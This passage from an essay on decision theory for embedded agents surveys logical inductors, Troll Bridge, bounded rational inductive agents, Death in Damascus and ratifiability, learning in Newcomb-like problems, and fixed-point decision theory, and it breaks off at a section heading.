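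The no-exploitation criterion doesn't rule out the problem, though some logical inductors may avoid it. In the comments on Garrabrant's post, one reader proposed funding extra traders to bet that each action has some minimum probability. A reply explained that the rich trader loses money only if the agent actually takes the $10 sometimes, so raising the expected frequency of that action isn't enough. Another comment pointed out that the payoffs in this example are easy to prove, so a market that immediately gave proven sentences probability 1 would get it right. But reasoning with probabilities was meant for decisions whose payoffs the agent can't prove in time and has to learn from experience.

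### Exploration

A designer can make the agent take the $10 sometimes. Under the rule Garrabrant considers, the agent takes any action to which the market gives a probability below some small ε, and otherwise maximises expected utility. This is a softer form of the chicken rule, with a low probability in place of a proof. An agent following this rule learns to take the $10 on all but about a fraction ε of days. An agent could also explore by rolling dice and taking a random action with probability ε.

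Even one experiment can be disastrous. A deeper problem is that the agent can take an action either because it seems best or as an experiment, and the results may differ. Suppose that the agent also gets a bonus, much larger than $10, when the market assigns a very high probability to its taking the $5. This is roughly Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that has exactly the same information as the agent. The market can't predict when the agent will explore, so the bonus on a given day is the same whichever bill an exploring agent picks. Each experiment therefore shows that taking the $10 bill earns $5 more. The agent learns to take the $10 almost every day, the market's probability that it will take the $5 falls, and the bonus disappears.

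The agent goes wrong in the same way in the Prisoner's Dilemma when its opponent is about equally powerful and tries to imitate it. Even if both start out cooperating, the opponent doesn't foresee the agent's exploratory defections, so the agent gets a high reward for them. The agent learns to defect, and the opponent gradually learns to predict this and defects too. The agent learns the value of an unexpected defection from its experiments, but it then defects as a policy, which its opponent can predict.

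### Troll Bridge

The environment can also respond to exploration directly. Demski's *Troll Bridge*, which credits all its results to Sam Eisenstat, starts from the program in *a counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*. That program's payoff depends on whether PA is consistent. In *Troll Bridge*, an agent wants to cross a bridge, and a troll will blow up the bridge if the agent crosses for a dumb reason, which in the simplest version means the agent's logic is inconsistent. The agent can also go through a stream, which is worse than crossing safely but better than being blown up.

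| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Agent crosses** | 10 | −10 |
| **Agent doesn't cross** | 0 | 0 |

Suppose an agent crosses only if PA proves that crossing yields 10. Let L be the sentence "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". The following argument can be carried out in PA.

1. Suppose that PA proves L, and that the agent crosses.
2. The agent crosses only if it finds a proof that crossing yields 10. So PA proves that crossing yields both 10 and −10, and therefore that the agent doesn't cross.
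3. PA can also verify that the agent found its proof and acted on it. So PA proves that the agent does cross, and PA is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.

Steps 1 to 4 show that if PA proves L, then L is true (□L → L), so by Löb's theorem PA proves L. The agent concludes that crossing leads to −10 and goes through the stream. But almost everyone believes that PA is consistent, in which case the troll would have let the agent pass.

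Since this agent acts only on proofs and can't prove that PA is consistent, nobody expected it to cross. But Demski finds it strange that the agent is certain the bridge would blow up. He compares this to the smoking lesion problem, where an agent refuses to smoke because smoking would be a sign of a disease that the agent can't affect. Here, crossing would be a sign that arithmetic is inconsistent.

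An agent that reasons with probabilities should do better, because it can accept a small risk. *Troll Bridge* considers an agent that assigns probability zero to anything PA refutes. If the agent assigns probability zero to either crossing or not crossing, it takes that action. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher conditional expected utility, and it doesn't cross if there is a tie. The troll now blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because it assigned probability zero to crossing.

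Suppose again that PA proves L and that the agent crosses. If the agent had assigned crossing a positive probability, it would have expected −10 from crossing and 0 from not crossing, so it would not have crossed. It must therefore have assigned probability zero to crossing, and the troll blows up the bridge. So □L → L holds again, L follows by Löb's theorem, and the agent is certain that crossing is bad.

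The size of the loss makes no difference, so the agent would give up the 10 even if the explosion reduced its payoff by only 0.000001. The agent's confidence that its logic is sound doesn't matter either, because the agent never weighs that probability. Demski thinks the agent makes an outright mistake here.

Exploration doesn't help the agent, because crossing on a whim is also a dumb reason. If the troll blows up the bridge when the agent explores, then a proof of L again leaves only bad ways to cross, and the same argument applies. A simple reinforcement learner, which learns from rewards without doing any logic, is different. If the troll punishes exploration, it may never find out that it can cross safely, but if it starts out optimistic enough, it crosses safely every time.

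All this assumes an agent whose beliefs already respect every proof. Demski maintains that the agent need only respect the proofs it finds, as long as it eventually finds this one. He also claims that an exploring agent with a logical inductor could cross many times, collecting 10 each time, then eventually find the proof and never cross again. The post doesn't include a proof of that claim, so the claim is less secure than the others. One commenter objected that an uncertain agent can cross without a proof if it has a favourable estimate, such as a 99% chance of getting 10. Demski answered that once the agent finds a valid proof of L, it must give L probability 1 and can no longer hold the favourable estimate.

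### Is refusing to cross a mistake?

Some readers of the post think that refusing to cross is correct. An agent that acts only on proofs would cross only if it had proved that crossing is safe, and therefore that its own logic is consistent. Only an inconsistent system can prove its own consistency. Anyone who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge should therefore expect an explosion, so it seems right for the agent to expect one too.

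Demski grants most of this for the proof-based agent, and he agrees that the conclusion is right for an observer, but he doubts whether an agent should use it when choosing. In his chess example, a player sees that moving the queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves, but reasons that only poor players endanger their queens, that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, and that the move is therefore bad. In the discussion he concedes that a player whose skill varies from day to day could sensibly take a foolish-looking move as a warning about the moves to follow. The reasoning becomes circular when the only reason to call the move foolish is that a fool would follow it up badly. He thinks the probabilistic agent reasons in this circular way, since it has no other reason to think crossing is a bad bet.

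The disagreement is about whether an agent can reasonably treat the consistency of its logic as depending on its action. Defenders of proof-based decision theory say it can, and that the troll sets an unfair test. One commenter argued that if the agent's code implies it won't do something and it then does it, arithmetic really would be inconsistent, and an agent that can't rule out inconsistency has no grounds to dismiss this. Demski doesn't find that idea absurd in itself. He objects that the agent's only reason to expect the explosion is that it expects it, and that thinking this way makes it miss out on the 10.

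There are a few ways to try to get the agent to cross, but each has a significant drawback. Dropping the chicken rule would block the argument, but it would let the more common spurious proofs back in. The agent could stop thinking before it reaches the proof against crossing, but that proof is short, and an agent that stops so early is left with its unreliable initial beliefs. Demski prefers an agent that learns the consequences of its actions from experience. After many safe crossings, it would expect another, even if it had a proof to the contrary. This approach gives up the principle that expectations about actions must respect every proven implication, and one commenter doubted that such an agent could be trusted in other situations.

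### Agents that test promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) bases a theory of choice on learning of this kind. The agent faces an endless series of decisions, each with finitely many options, and receives a reward between 0 and 1 each time. The theory assigns no reward to options the agent doesn't take, so there are no counterfactuals to get wrong. With each choice, the agent states an estimate of the reward it will get.

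The agent also has a list of hypotheses, for example all programs that run within some time limit. In each round a hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. A bounded rational inductive agent has to meet two conditions:

- It doesn't overestimate. In the long run, its average estimate is no higher than its average reward.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have good reason to reject it. There must be test rounds, in which the agent takes the recommended option, and the sum of (reward − promise) over those rounds must fall without limit.

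A single round can lower that sum by at most 1, so the agent has to test such a hypothesis infinitely often. It may ignore a hypothesis if the rewards keep falling short of those promised. If the promised rewards do arrive, the agent's estimate must eventually be at least as high as they are, and the rewards the agent receives must then keep up with its estimate.

An auction produces an agent of this kind. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its money if it has less than that. The highest bidder picks the action, pays its bid and keeps the reward, and the winning bid becomes the agent's estimate. Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, for instance 1/(n × i²) for the ith hypothesis in round n. These allowances shrink towards zero, but for any one hypothesis they add up to infinity, so even a bankrupt hypothesis eventually gets another try. The agent needs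 slightly more computing time than the hypotheses. Otherwise, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, always recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1, and the agent would never test it.

Oesterheld and colleagues apply this to a choice between two options. Option a₀ pays 1/2. Option a₁ pays 1 if the agent's program chooses a₀ on this problem, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew every logical fact would know its own choice, and would therefore know that the other option was better. It would then choose the other option, contradicting what it knew. A bounded rational inductive agent avoids this contradiction. Taking a₀ always pays the 1/2 predicted by the hypothesis "take a₀ and expect 1/2", so the agent must average at least 1/2. Since a₁ pays nothing whenever the agent takes it, the agent takes a₀ in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

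Suppose that in round t the agent chooses between a guaranteed reward x and the 2^t-th binary digit of π, which pays 1 or 0. A hypothesis that recommends the guaranteed reward and promises x is always exactly right. If the agent can't predict the digits any better than a coin toss, a hypothesis that recommends the digit and promises slightly less than 1/2 also does well when tested. The agent must therefore average at least the larger of x and 1/2, so it must learn to take the digit when x is below 1/2 and the guaranteed reward when x is above it. The general theorem guarantees the agent at least the average payoff of any option whose payoffs it can't predict with its computing power. Nobody has proved that the digits of π are this unpredictable.

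A similar theorem about guaranteed payoffs implies that these agents learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem and, if PA is consistent, to cross the bridge in the original Troll Bridge problem. When an agent follows a hypothesis that recommends crossing and promises the reward for a safe crossing, it always receives that reward, and it has no rule for disregarding this record because of a Löbian proof. If the troll instead blew up the bridge whenever the agent tested a hypothesis, the agent would learn not to cross.

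Other theories of learning ask agents to minimise regret, the gap between what they got and what the best option would have given them. Agents can do this here if they can randomise in a way the environment can't predict. Oesterheld and colleagues don't want rationality to depend on randomising, and give a version of Newcomb's problem in which minimising regret is a bad idea. If p is the probability that the agent takes option a₁, then a₁ is worth 1/4 + p/2, and a₂ is worth p/4 more than a₁. An agent that always takes a₁ gets 3/4 and has a regret of 1/4, while one that always takes a₂ has no regret but gets only 1/4.

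For games between two such agents, the main result is a folk theorem, which shows that many different outcomes are possible. In the long run, each agent averages at least the payoff it can guarantee itself with a single fixed action, whatever the other does. Conversely, for any pattern of joint play that gives both players more than their guaranteed payoffs, some pair of bounded rational inductive agents converges to a pattern as close to it as one likes. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 0, 1, 2 and 3, defecting guarantees 1 and mutual cooperation gives 2, so two such agents can learn to cooperate almost all the time, whereas learners that minimise regret end up defecting. The bounded rational inductive agents cooperate even though each tries to maximise only its reward in the current round, so this result differs from the familiar one in which the threat of future punishment sustains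 cooperation.

The theorem shows that cooperative pairs exist, not that any two such agents will cooperate. In the proof, the two agents coordinate their randomness. They cooperate in most rounds, but in a few rounds one tests its hypotheses while the other picks the action that gives the tester the lowest payoff. The agent therefore tests the hypothesis "defect and expect 3" only when its opponent also defects, so it gets 1 each time and rejects the hypothesis. Garrabrant's exploring agent learned to defect because its opponent didn't anticipate its experiments, but here the opponent does anticipate them, so the agents keep cooperating.

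## When does a decision stay best once you expect to make it?

Learning agents find out by trial what their choices lead to. Philosophers have studied what an agent should conclude by reasoning alone when expecting to choose an option changes how good that option looks. The standard case is Death in Damascus, which Allan Gibbard and William Harper introduced in the 1970s. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares give this version. Death tells a traveller in Damascus that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay, or pay $1 to flee to Aleppo. She survives only if she and Death are in different cities, and survival is worth $1,000 to her. Death chose his city yesterday and can't change it, but he based his choice on a prediction of where she would be, and his predictions are perfect.

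| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stay in Damascus** | 0 | 1,000 |
| **Flee to Aleppo** | 999 | −1 |

If the traveller is sure that she will stay, she is also sure that Death is in Damascus. Her journey can't move him, so a causal decision theorist advises her to flee. If she is sure that she will flee, she is also sure that Death is in Aleppo, and the same theorist advises her to stay. Each choice looks wrong as soon as she expects to make it. The function from expectations to choices maps "stay" to "flee" and "flee" to "stay", so neither is a fixed point.

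The philosopher Richard Jeffrey called the missing property ratifiability. An act is ratifiable if no alternative looks better supposing the agent has decided on that act. This separates the decision from the act, since someone who has decided to stay can still ask how she would fare if she fled. Neither of the traveller's options is ratifiable. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes is ratifiable but taking only box B is not, because an agent who has decided to take only box B expects to find the million there and would get another $1,000 by taking both. Schwarz treats ratifiability as part of any sensible causal decision theory, and he knows of nobody who defends choosing an act while knowing that another is guaranteed to be better.

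### Deliberating until the credences settle

The traveller doesn't have to be certain what she will do. Brian Skyrms modelled deliberation as changes in an agent's credences (degrees of belief) about her own act as she evaluates her options. Frank Arntzenius and James Joyce later applied his model to unstable problems such as this one. Let f be the traveller's credence that she will go to Aleppo. Death is always right, so f is also her credence that Death is in Aleppo.

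- Staying is worth 1000f.
- Fleeing is worth 1000(1 − f) − 1.

If f starts at 0.1, staying is worth 100 and fleeing 899. But Joyce argues that it would be premature to flee at this point, because the calculation has given the traveller new information. She expects herself to take the better option, so she should now raise f. A higher f makes it more likely that Death is in Aleppo, so fleeing looks less attractive than before, and she has to evaluate both options again. If she became certain of the better option each time, she would swing back and forth forever. If she adjusts f gradually, she stops where the two options are equally good:

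1000f = 1000(1 − f) − 1, so f = 999/2000 = 0.4995

She ends up with a credence of 0.4995 in going to Aleppo and 0.5005 in staying, and values both options at $499.50. If f rose above 0.4995, staying would look better and she would lower it, and if it fell below, she would raise it. So she does have a stable belief, but it leaves her undecided. Schwarz notes that it can be proved that every decision problem has an equilibrium in Skyrms's models, but that some problems can lack one if we model indecision differently.

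### What an equilibrium settles

The equilibrium determines what the traveller believes she will do, but causal decision theorists disagree about what this implies for how she should act. Joyce says she may go to either city. Arntzenius thinks the theory determines only what she should believe, not which act is rational. She could toss a mental coin that comes up "stay" with probability 0.5005, but Levinstein and Soares assume that Death can predict the toss. Plommer (2015), in *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, argues that one proposal for ending deliberation in mixed decisions like this miscalculates expected utility in many cases, and tentatively defends Joyce's alternative.

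The traveller dies whatever she does. She values each option at $499.50 because she thinks Death is about equally likely to be in either city, even though she knows he will be in whichever one she chooses. Staying actually yields $0 and fleeing to Aleppo yields −$1, so the equilibrium permits her to choose the worse option.

A problem can also have several equilibria, some better than others. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) describes a coordination game against an opponent who picks an action with the same probabilities as the agent. Both players get 2 if they both choose a, 1 if they both choose b, and nothing if they differ. Always choosing a, always choosing b, and choosing a with probability 1/3 are all equilibria, with average utilities of 2, 1 and 2/3 respectively. An agent that starts out expecting to choose a less than a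 third of the time finds b better and becomes more confident that it will choose b. It reaches an equilibrium with half the utility of the best one, and no further deliberation of this kind will move it. To do better, it would have to compare the equilibria by their average utility.

### May an agent assign probabilities to its own acts?

Calculating f assumes that the traveller has credences about what she is about to do. The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn rejected such credences in 1977, and Isaac Levi defended the same position under the slogan "deliberation crowds out prediction". As Spohn explains in *Reversing 30 Years of Discussion*, an agent forms an intention from her desires and her beliefs about what each act would lead to. She can then predict that she will carry it out, but this prediction results from the decision and plays no part in making it. A model of the decision should therefore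 contain probabilities for events given each act, but none for the acts themselves. The acts then have no causes in the model, and anything they don't affect is independent of them. In Newcomb's problem this makes the predictor's forecast independent of the agent's choice, so she takes both boxes.

Joyce and Alan Hájek take the opposite view, Hájek in a 2016 paper titled *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*. Joyce's treatment of Death in Damascus depends on credences about acts, because the traveller's opinion about her own plans is her evidence of where Death is. If she ignored it, she would be deciding without information that is readily available to her.

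Spohn came to doubt his own principle. An agent who adopts a strategy for tomorrow gives probabilities to tomorrow's acts. She can also predict her own choices as she predicts other people's, from beliefs and desires, and she has much more data about herself. Both points concern later choices, so Levi's slogan could still hold for the present one. The chicken rule in proof-based decision theory enforces something similar, but agents that use a logical inductor do assign probabilities to their own current acts.

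When Spohn includes the decision itself in the model as an event, the decision can have effects other than the act. He illustrates this with Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A scientist will pay a person $10,000 if a brain scan shows by midnight that she intends to drink a toxin at noon the next day, which would make her ill for a few hours. By noon the scan is over, so she seems to have no reason to drink, and therefore no way to honestly intend to. Spohn replies that if she really decides before midnight, that single decision causes both the scan result and the drinking. He concludes that she should decide to drink and then do so without reconsidering.

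Spohn applies the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem. If the agent's decision causes both the prediction and the act, a causal decision theorist can recommend taking one box. He admits this may be the weak part of his account, since the agent must have been committed to taking one box all along, perhaps without ever having thought about it.

### Does instability count against causal decision theory?

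Levinstein and Soares argue against causal decision theory with a variant of the problem by the philosopher Arif Ahmed. In it, fleeing is free, and for $1 the traveller can buy a truly random coin to decide where she goes. Death can foresee whether she buys the coin but not how it lands, so she survives half the time if she buys it and certainly dies if she doesn't. But whatever she believes about where Death is, the causal calculation values at least one of the two cities at 500 or more and the coin at only 499, so she doesn't buy it.

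Levinstein and Soares allow that some other version of causal decision theory might recommend the coin. Their more general example keeps the free choice between the cities and adds a third option, paying $1,001 to climb Mount Olympus. Surviving there is worth −1 after the cost of the climb, and dying there is worth 500 overall because anyone who dies there gets to talk with the gods.

| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo | Death on Olympus |
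| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Stay in Damascus** | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| **Flee to Aleppo** | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
| **Climb Olympus** | −1 | −1 | 500 |

Climbing is the worst option in every column, so on any standard version of causal decision theory the traveller won't climb, however her deliberation goes. But Death is always where she is, so the only possible results are 0 in Damascus, 0 in Aleppo and 500 on Olympus. Climbing is therefore the best option, but it isn't ratifiable, because once she has decided to climb, she expects Death on Olympus and would rather be in either city.

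Levinstein and Soares recommend functional decision theory, under which the traveller considers what would follow if her decision procedure returned each option, including how Death's prediction would change. In the original problem, staying yields 0 and fleeing yields −1, so she stays, and expecting to stay gives her no reason to leave. Whether a decision is stable thus depends on what the agent holds fixed when she imagines acting differently. The theory needs an account of logical counterfactuals, and Levinstein and Soares concede that they don't have a full one.

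Causal theorists have mostly replied to a different example, Andy Egan's Murder Lesion. A woman is deciding whether to shoot a despot. A hit is worth 10, a miss −30, and not shooting 0. One person in five has a brain lesion that makes people both more willing to shoot and certain to miss. People without the lesion never miss. At first, the expected value of shooting is 0.2 × (−30) + 0.8 × 10 = 2, so she seems to have reason to shoot. But 80% of people with the lesion shoot and only 10% of the others do, so two thirds of those who shoot have the lesion. Once she is sure she will shoot, the expected value of shooting falls to about −16.7.

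Armendt (2019), in *Causal Decision Theory and Decision Instability*, denies that this case is a counterexample, and allows a rational agent to stop deliberating when the burden of continuing or some other constraint requires it. Bales (2020), in *Intentions and instability*, argues that Egan's objection fails if the options an agent chooses between are intentions. On Joyce's account, deliberation continues past the first calculation until the woman's credence that she has the lesion is 1/4, where shooting and not shooting are both worth 0. Levinstein and Soares answer that if shooting were an almost perfect sign of the lesion, agents in this equilibrium would still shoot a quarter of the time and would average −7.5, while those who never shoot get 0. Their own theory gives no single answer because the case doesn't specify how the lesion affects the decision, but it recommends shooting on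 one way of filling in the details.

Appealing to further deliberation doesn't help with Olympus, because the causal recommendation there is the same whatever the traveller's credences. A causal theorist can still say that Death has already gone somewhere and that climbing is worse wherever he is. Causal theorists give the same defence in Newcomb's problem, and also complain that such problems reward irrationality. Spohn, who says he was once an ardent defender of taking both boxes, now finds that complaint self-pitying.

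### When causal and evidential deliberation agree

Deliberation may also bring evidential decision theory closer to causal decision theory. Ellery Eells and Jeffrey suggested that whatever lets the predictor in Newcomb's problem foresee the choice must work through the agent's beliefs and desires. An agent who knows her own beliefs and desires already has that information, so she learns nothing more about the money from her act. She then has no evidential reason to leave the $1,000, so she takes both boxes.

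*Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory* (Huttegger, 2023) examines whether deliberation leads there. Let d be the probability of the million given that the agent takes one box, minus its probability given that she takes both. An evidential agent prefers one box if 1,000,000 × d is more than 1,000, or d > 0.001. As she deliberates, she becomes more confident that she will take whichever option currently looks better.

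Skyrms assumed that d shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain of either act. An undecided agent with a large d moves towards taking one box. As she becomes more confident, d falls, and she stops when it reaches 0.001, almost certain to take one box. If her confidence drops, d rises and she moves back to that point. So only an agent who was already almost certain to take both boxes ends up taking both.

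Huttegger objects that at this point the agent still thinks her act carries information about the money, so she has reason to keep deliberating. In his model, d keeps shrinking as she learns about her own inclinations, even when the two options look equally good. Eventually it falls below 0.001 and taking both boxes looks better. From almost any starting point, she becomes certain that she will take both.

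This requires what Huttegger calls integrity. The agent must believe that her choice depends only on her credences, her utilities and a decision rule she accepts. If she thinks the predictor knows something about her that she can't discover by reflection, d may stay above 0.001 and she may take one box. In that case, causal and evidential theorists still disagree.

Even an agent with integrity needs very good self-knowledge, since with these payoffs a difference of a tenth of a percentage point is enough to change her choice. In *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein argue that people are never fully reliable about their own credences. They imagine Jane, whose credence in rain is 1/2, although she is only 50% confident that it is. Someone offers her a bet that pays $2 if her credence in rain isn't 1/2 and costs her $1 if it is. She calculates that the bet is worth 50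 cents and takes it, but she is certain to lose because her credence is in fact 1/2. Isaacs and Levinstein propose evaluating an agent's acts using the credences she would have if she knew her actual beliefs, utilities and options. Under this proposal Jane should refuse the bet, but she may be unable to tell that she should.

### What learners converge to

Bell and colleagues show that ratifiability also limits agents that don't deliberate. They study value-based reinforcement learners, which estimate the future reward from each action and increasingly choose the action with the highest estimate. The reward may depend on both the agent's action and its policy, which includes the probability of each action. For example, an autonomous car that drives carefully on randomly chosen days may find that this works well. But if other drivers learn that this type of car is always careful, they may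 cut it off more often.

The theorem has two main conditions. In the limit, the agent must almost always choose an action with the highest estimate, and if its policy converges, its estimates must become accurate for that policy. Then the agent can only converge to a ratifiable policy, one that only uses actions with the highest expected reward given that policy. If another action were better, the agent's estimates would eventually reflect this and it would switch.

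In their version of Newcomb's problem, let p be the probability that the agent takes one box. Taking one box has an expected reward of 10p, and taking both has an expected reward of 10p + 5. Taking both is always better by 5, so a learner whose policy converges must end up always taking both, for an average reward of 5. A policy of always taking one box would earn 10. This result depends on the predictor responding to the agent's probabilities. If the predictor foresees each action with fixed accuracy, the problem becomes an ordinary one where each action has a fixed average reward, and a value-based learner can learn to take one box.

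In Death in Damascus, if Death knows the agent's probabilities but can't predict the random draw, choosing each city half the time is both optimal and the only ratifiable policy. Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, which generalises Brouwer's, guarantees that a ratifiable policy exists whenever rewards and transitions vary continuously with the policy, but not that a learner will find it. A learner that usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally explores at random never chooses the two cities with equal probability, so its policy can't converge in Death in Damascus.

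Learners that randomise more smoothly can do better. In simulations where Aleppo pays 5 even if Death is there, they reliably reached the optimal policy of going to Aleppo two thirds of the time if their randomness decreased slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues construct a problem with three actions in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose each action with equal probability. A learner close to that policy tends to move away from it, so the learner's policy almost surely never settles.

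An agent can avoid these limits by estimating the value of whole policies instead of individual actions. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) cites the theorem as a reason for doing this and implements a small agent for Newcomb-like problems that plans with worst-case expectations.

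## Can an agent choose the best self-fulfilling belief?

An agent that compares whole policies can also compare the expectations it might have about itself. The philosopher Hilary Greaves published a simple case of this, called Leap, in 2013. Bob wants to jump across a chasm. If he jumps believing to degree x that he will make it, his chance of making it is x. How confident should he be?

Evidence can't settle this, because any credence from 0 to 1 would be accurate once Bob had it. Greaves adapted a version of Skyrms's deliberation to beliefs, and it also permits every credence. But Bob wants to survive, so it seems he should be certain that he will make it, since he would then be right and would live.

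Fixed-point decision theory (FixDT) turns this into a general rule. Garrabrant named it, and Demski wrote an exposition that draws on several researchers' ideas.

### Beliefs as functions

An agent normally starts with a probability distribution over possible worlds. In Leap, this would set Bob's chance of success before he could choose anything, since a Bob who starts out 10% confident has a 10% chance. FixDT instead represents the agent's initial belief as a function b, which takes a probability distribution p and returns the distribution b(p) that would be accurate if the agent adopted p. In Leap, b(x) = x, where x is Bob's confidence that he will succeed. If an agent thinks its opinions don't affect the world, b returns the same distribution for every p, so an ordinary prior is the special case where b is constant.

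The agent then settles on a p that meets two requirements:

- Epistemic: b(p) = p, so the agent's probabilities are accurate given that it has them.
- Instrumental: no other p with b(p) = p has a higher expected utility.

This gives a precise form to the suggestion in *On decision-prediction fixed points* that the real decision is which fixed point to be in.

Some functions have no fixed point. Let X be the sentence "the agent gives X a probability below ½", which resembles the market's sentence about its own price. For X, b jumps from 1 down to 0 at ½, so b(p) never equals p. Demski rules this out by requiring b to be continuous, which guarantees a fixed point. For a single yes-or-no event, b(0) is at least 0 and b(1) is at most 1, so the graph of b starts on or above the diagonal b(p) = p and ends on or below it. A continuous graph must therefore meet the diagonal somewhere. Brouwer's theorem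 gives the same result for distributions over any finite number of possibilities.

A continuous b can only approximate the truth about X, by falling steeply from 1 to 0 near ½. Its fixed point lies in the steep part. Demski regards this as a limit on how exactly the agent knows its own probabilities. Alternatively, we can keep the jump at ½ and let b return a set of values there, in this case the interval from 0 to 1. Kakutani's theorem then guarantees a p that belongs to b(p), and for X this p is ½.

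FixDT requires no separate account of action, because it treats an action as a part of the world that depends on what the agent believes. Suppose the probability that a robot's motor turns on always equals the probability the robot assigns to that event. Every probability is then a fixed point, and the robot picks the one with the highest expected utility, which amounts to choosing the best action in the ordinary way.

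One objection to FixDT is that an inaccurate belief could be more useful than an accurate one. Suppose Bob's chance of making the jump is 0.2 + 0.6x, where x is his credence that he will make it. Only a credence of 50% is accurate, but certainty would give him an 80% chance. FixDT's defenders reply that Bob can't become certain for that reason. If he adopts certainty because it gives him an 80% chance, he really believes his chance is 80%, and a credence of 80% gives him only a 68% chance. A credence of 68% gives him about 61%, and so on down to 50%. The reply works if Bob's chance depends on what he really expects, but not if it depends on what he can talk himself into just before he jumps.

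### A motor that responds to belief

In Leap, b is known and every belief is a fixed point. A harder example is a robot whose motor responds to p, the probability the robot gives to the motor turning on. The motor's actual chance of turning on is

f(p) = 3p² − 2p³

The robot gets utility 1 if the motor runs and 0 if it stays idle. The fixed points satisfy 3p² − 2p³ = p, or p(2p − 1)(p − 1) = 0, so they are 0, ½ and 1. Under FixDT, the robot should be certain that the motor will turn on, and the motor then does.

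If we apply f repeatedly, the fixed points behave differently:

| Times applied | Starting from 0.6 | Starting from 0.4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.352 |
| 2 | 0.716 | 0.284 |
| 3 | 0.803 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.899 | 0.101 |
| 5 | 0.972 | 0.028 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 |

The points 0 and 1 attract nearby values and ½ repels them because of the slope of f, which is 6p(1 − p). At ½ the slope is 1.5, so each step multiplies a small distance from ½ by about 1.5. At 0 and 1 the slope is zero, so each step shrinks a small distance to almost nothing.

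Now suppose the robot isn't sure how its motor works. It also considers the false hypothesis g(p) = p/2, which implies that the motor turns on half as often as the robot expects. FixDT combines hypotheses by taking a weighted average, as one does with ordinary probabilities. With equal weights, the robot's overall belief is

h(p) = ½f(p) + ½g(p) = p/4 + 3p²/2 − p³

Zero is still a fixed point. Any other would have to satisfy p² − 3p/2 + ¾ = 0, or (p − ¾)² + 3/16 = 0, and no real number does. So the robot can only believe that the motor will stay off, and the motor then does stay off. Both f and g predict this at p = 0, so the two hypotheses keep their equal weights. The robot gets 0 every time and never sees evidence that would change its belief.

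Demski compares this to the rich trader in a logical inductor whose untested bet keeps an agent away from the $10 bill.

### What the agent can learn

The difficulty is that an agent observes events but not their probabilities. It can reward a hypothesis for pulling p towards what then happened. But if p is a fixed point of the true hypothesis, that hypothesis doesn't pull p at all, so the agent has no obvious way to reward it for recognising the fixed point. Demski is pessimistic and concludes, though without a proof, that an agent can probably learn attracting fixed points but not repelling ones. When p is close to an attracting point, events occur with a frequency even closer to it, so hypotheses that pull p towards the point gain weight. When p is close to a repelling point, the frequency is further from the point than p is, so hypotheses that pull p towards the point lose weight.

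The robot can learn about its motor if it starts with 90% of the weight on f. The average then has fixed points at 0, 0.564 and 0.936, and the robot chooses 0.936. The motor turns on with probability 0.988, as f predicts, while g predicts 0.468. One success raises the weight of f to 95%, and further successes bring the robot close to certainty.

But attraction isn't enough. The point 1 attracts under f whatever weight f has, but the average has a fixed point other than 0 only if f has at least 80% of the weight. Even at 90%, the motor has a 1.2% chance of failing on the first attempt. That would cut f's weight to about 16%, and the robot would then stay at 0.

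An attracting fixed point can also be bad. A motor that turns on with probability 2p − 3p² + 2p³ has the same three fixed points, but now ½ attracts and the other two repel. If the robot is 99% confident that this motor will turn on, it turns on 98% of the time, so experience keeps moving the robot's confidence towards ½. Demski considers building motors that shift the robot's probability towards the better outcome before responding to it. But the design of such a motor has to specify which outcome is better, so the motor makes the decision instead of the robot.

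The agent could also bias its own predictions towards success. Demski imagines a news network whose forecasts of bank runs affect how many there are. Each week there are about 5% more runs than it forecast, so honest corrections keep pushing its forecasts up. It could publish numbers 10% below its honest estimates, but those numbers would no longer be accurate probabilities, and viewers who noticed could add the 10% back.

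Some commenters on the proposal were less worried. One saw nothing wrong with restricting the agent to attracting fixed points, and sketched how such an agent could learn what it controls. Suppose an agent watches two switches. It controls one and the other behaves like a fair coin, but the agent doesn't know which is which. It has one hypothesis for each possibility and always adopts an attracting fixed point of their average. If the first switch mostly ends up where the agent wants it and the second looks random, the hypothesis that the agent controls the first switch gains weight, and the agent's later choices follow that hypothesis.

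Another commenter doubted that the failure matters. If doing a handstand under a full moon with a burning banknote between one's toes brought about utopia, the commenter argued, nobody would find out, and we don't expect any theory of learning to fix that. The commenter also thought an agent could find repelling points by exploring. If its beliefs move outwards everywhere around some region, there must be a fixed point inside, which the agent can try and then correct. Demski accepted the handstand comparison, but replied that exploration can't confirm a fixed point the agent doesn't already believe in, because trying it would require the agent to hold a belief it considers inaccurate. He also argued that a hypothesis earns no reliable profit by keeping the agent at a repelling point, so the hypothesis eventually loses influence.

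The commenter answered that if a hypothesis rules out a real fixed point, it makes false predictions there and so loses weight once the agent gets close. This is true of the first motor at p = 1, where g predicts a 50% chance that the motor turns on, but it always does. But with equal weights on f and g, the robot considers only the belief 0 accurate, so it has no other belief to explore. Exploration helps agents that already recognise several fixed points, or that are allowed to temporarily hold beliefs they consider inaccurate.

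### Paying for accurate forecasts

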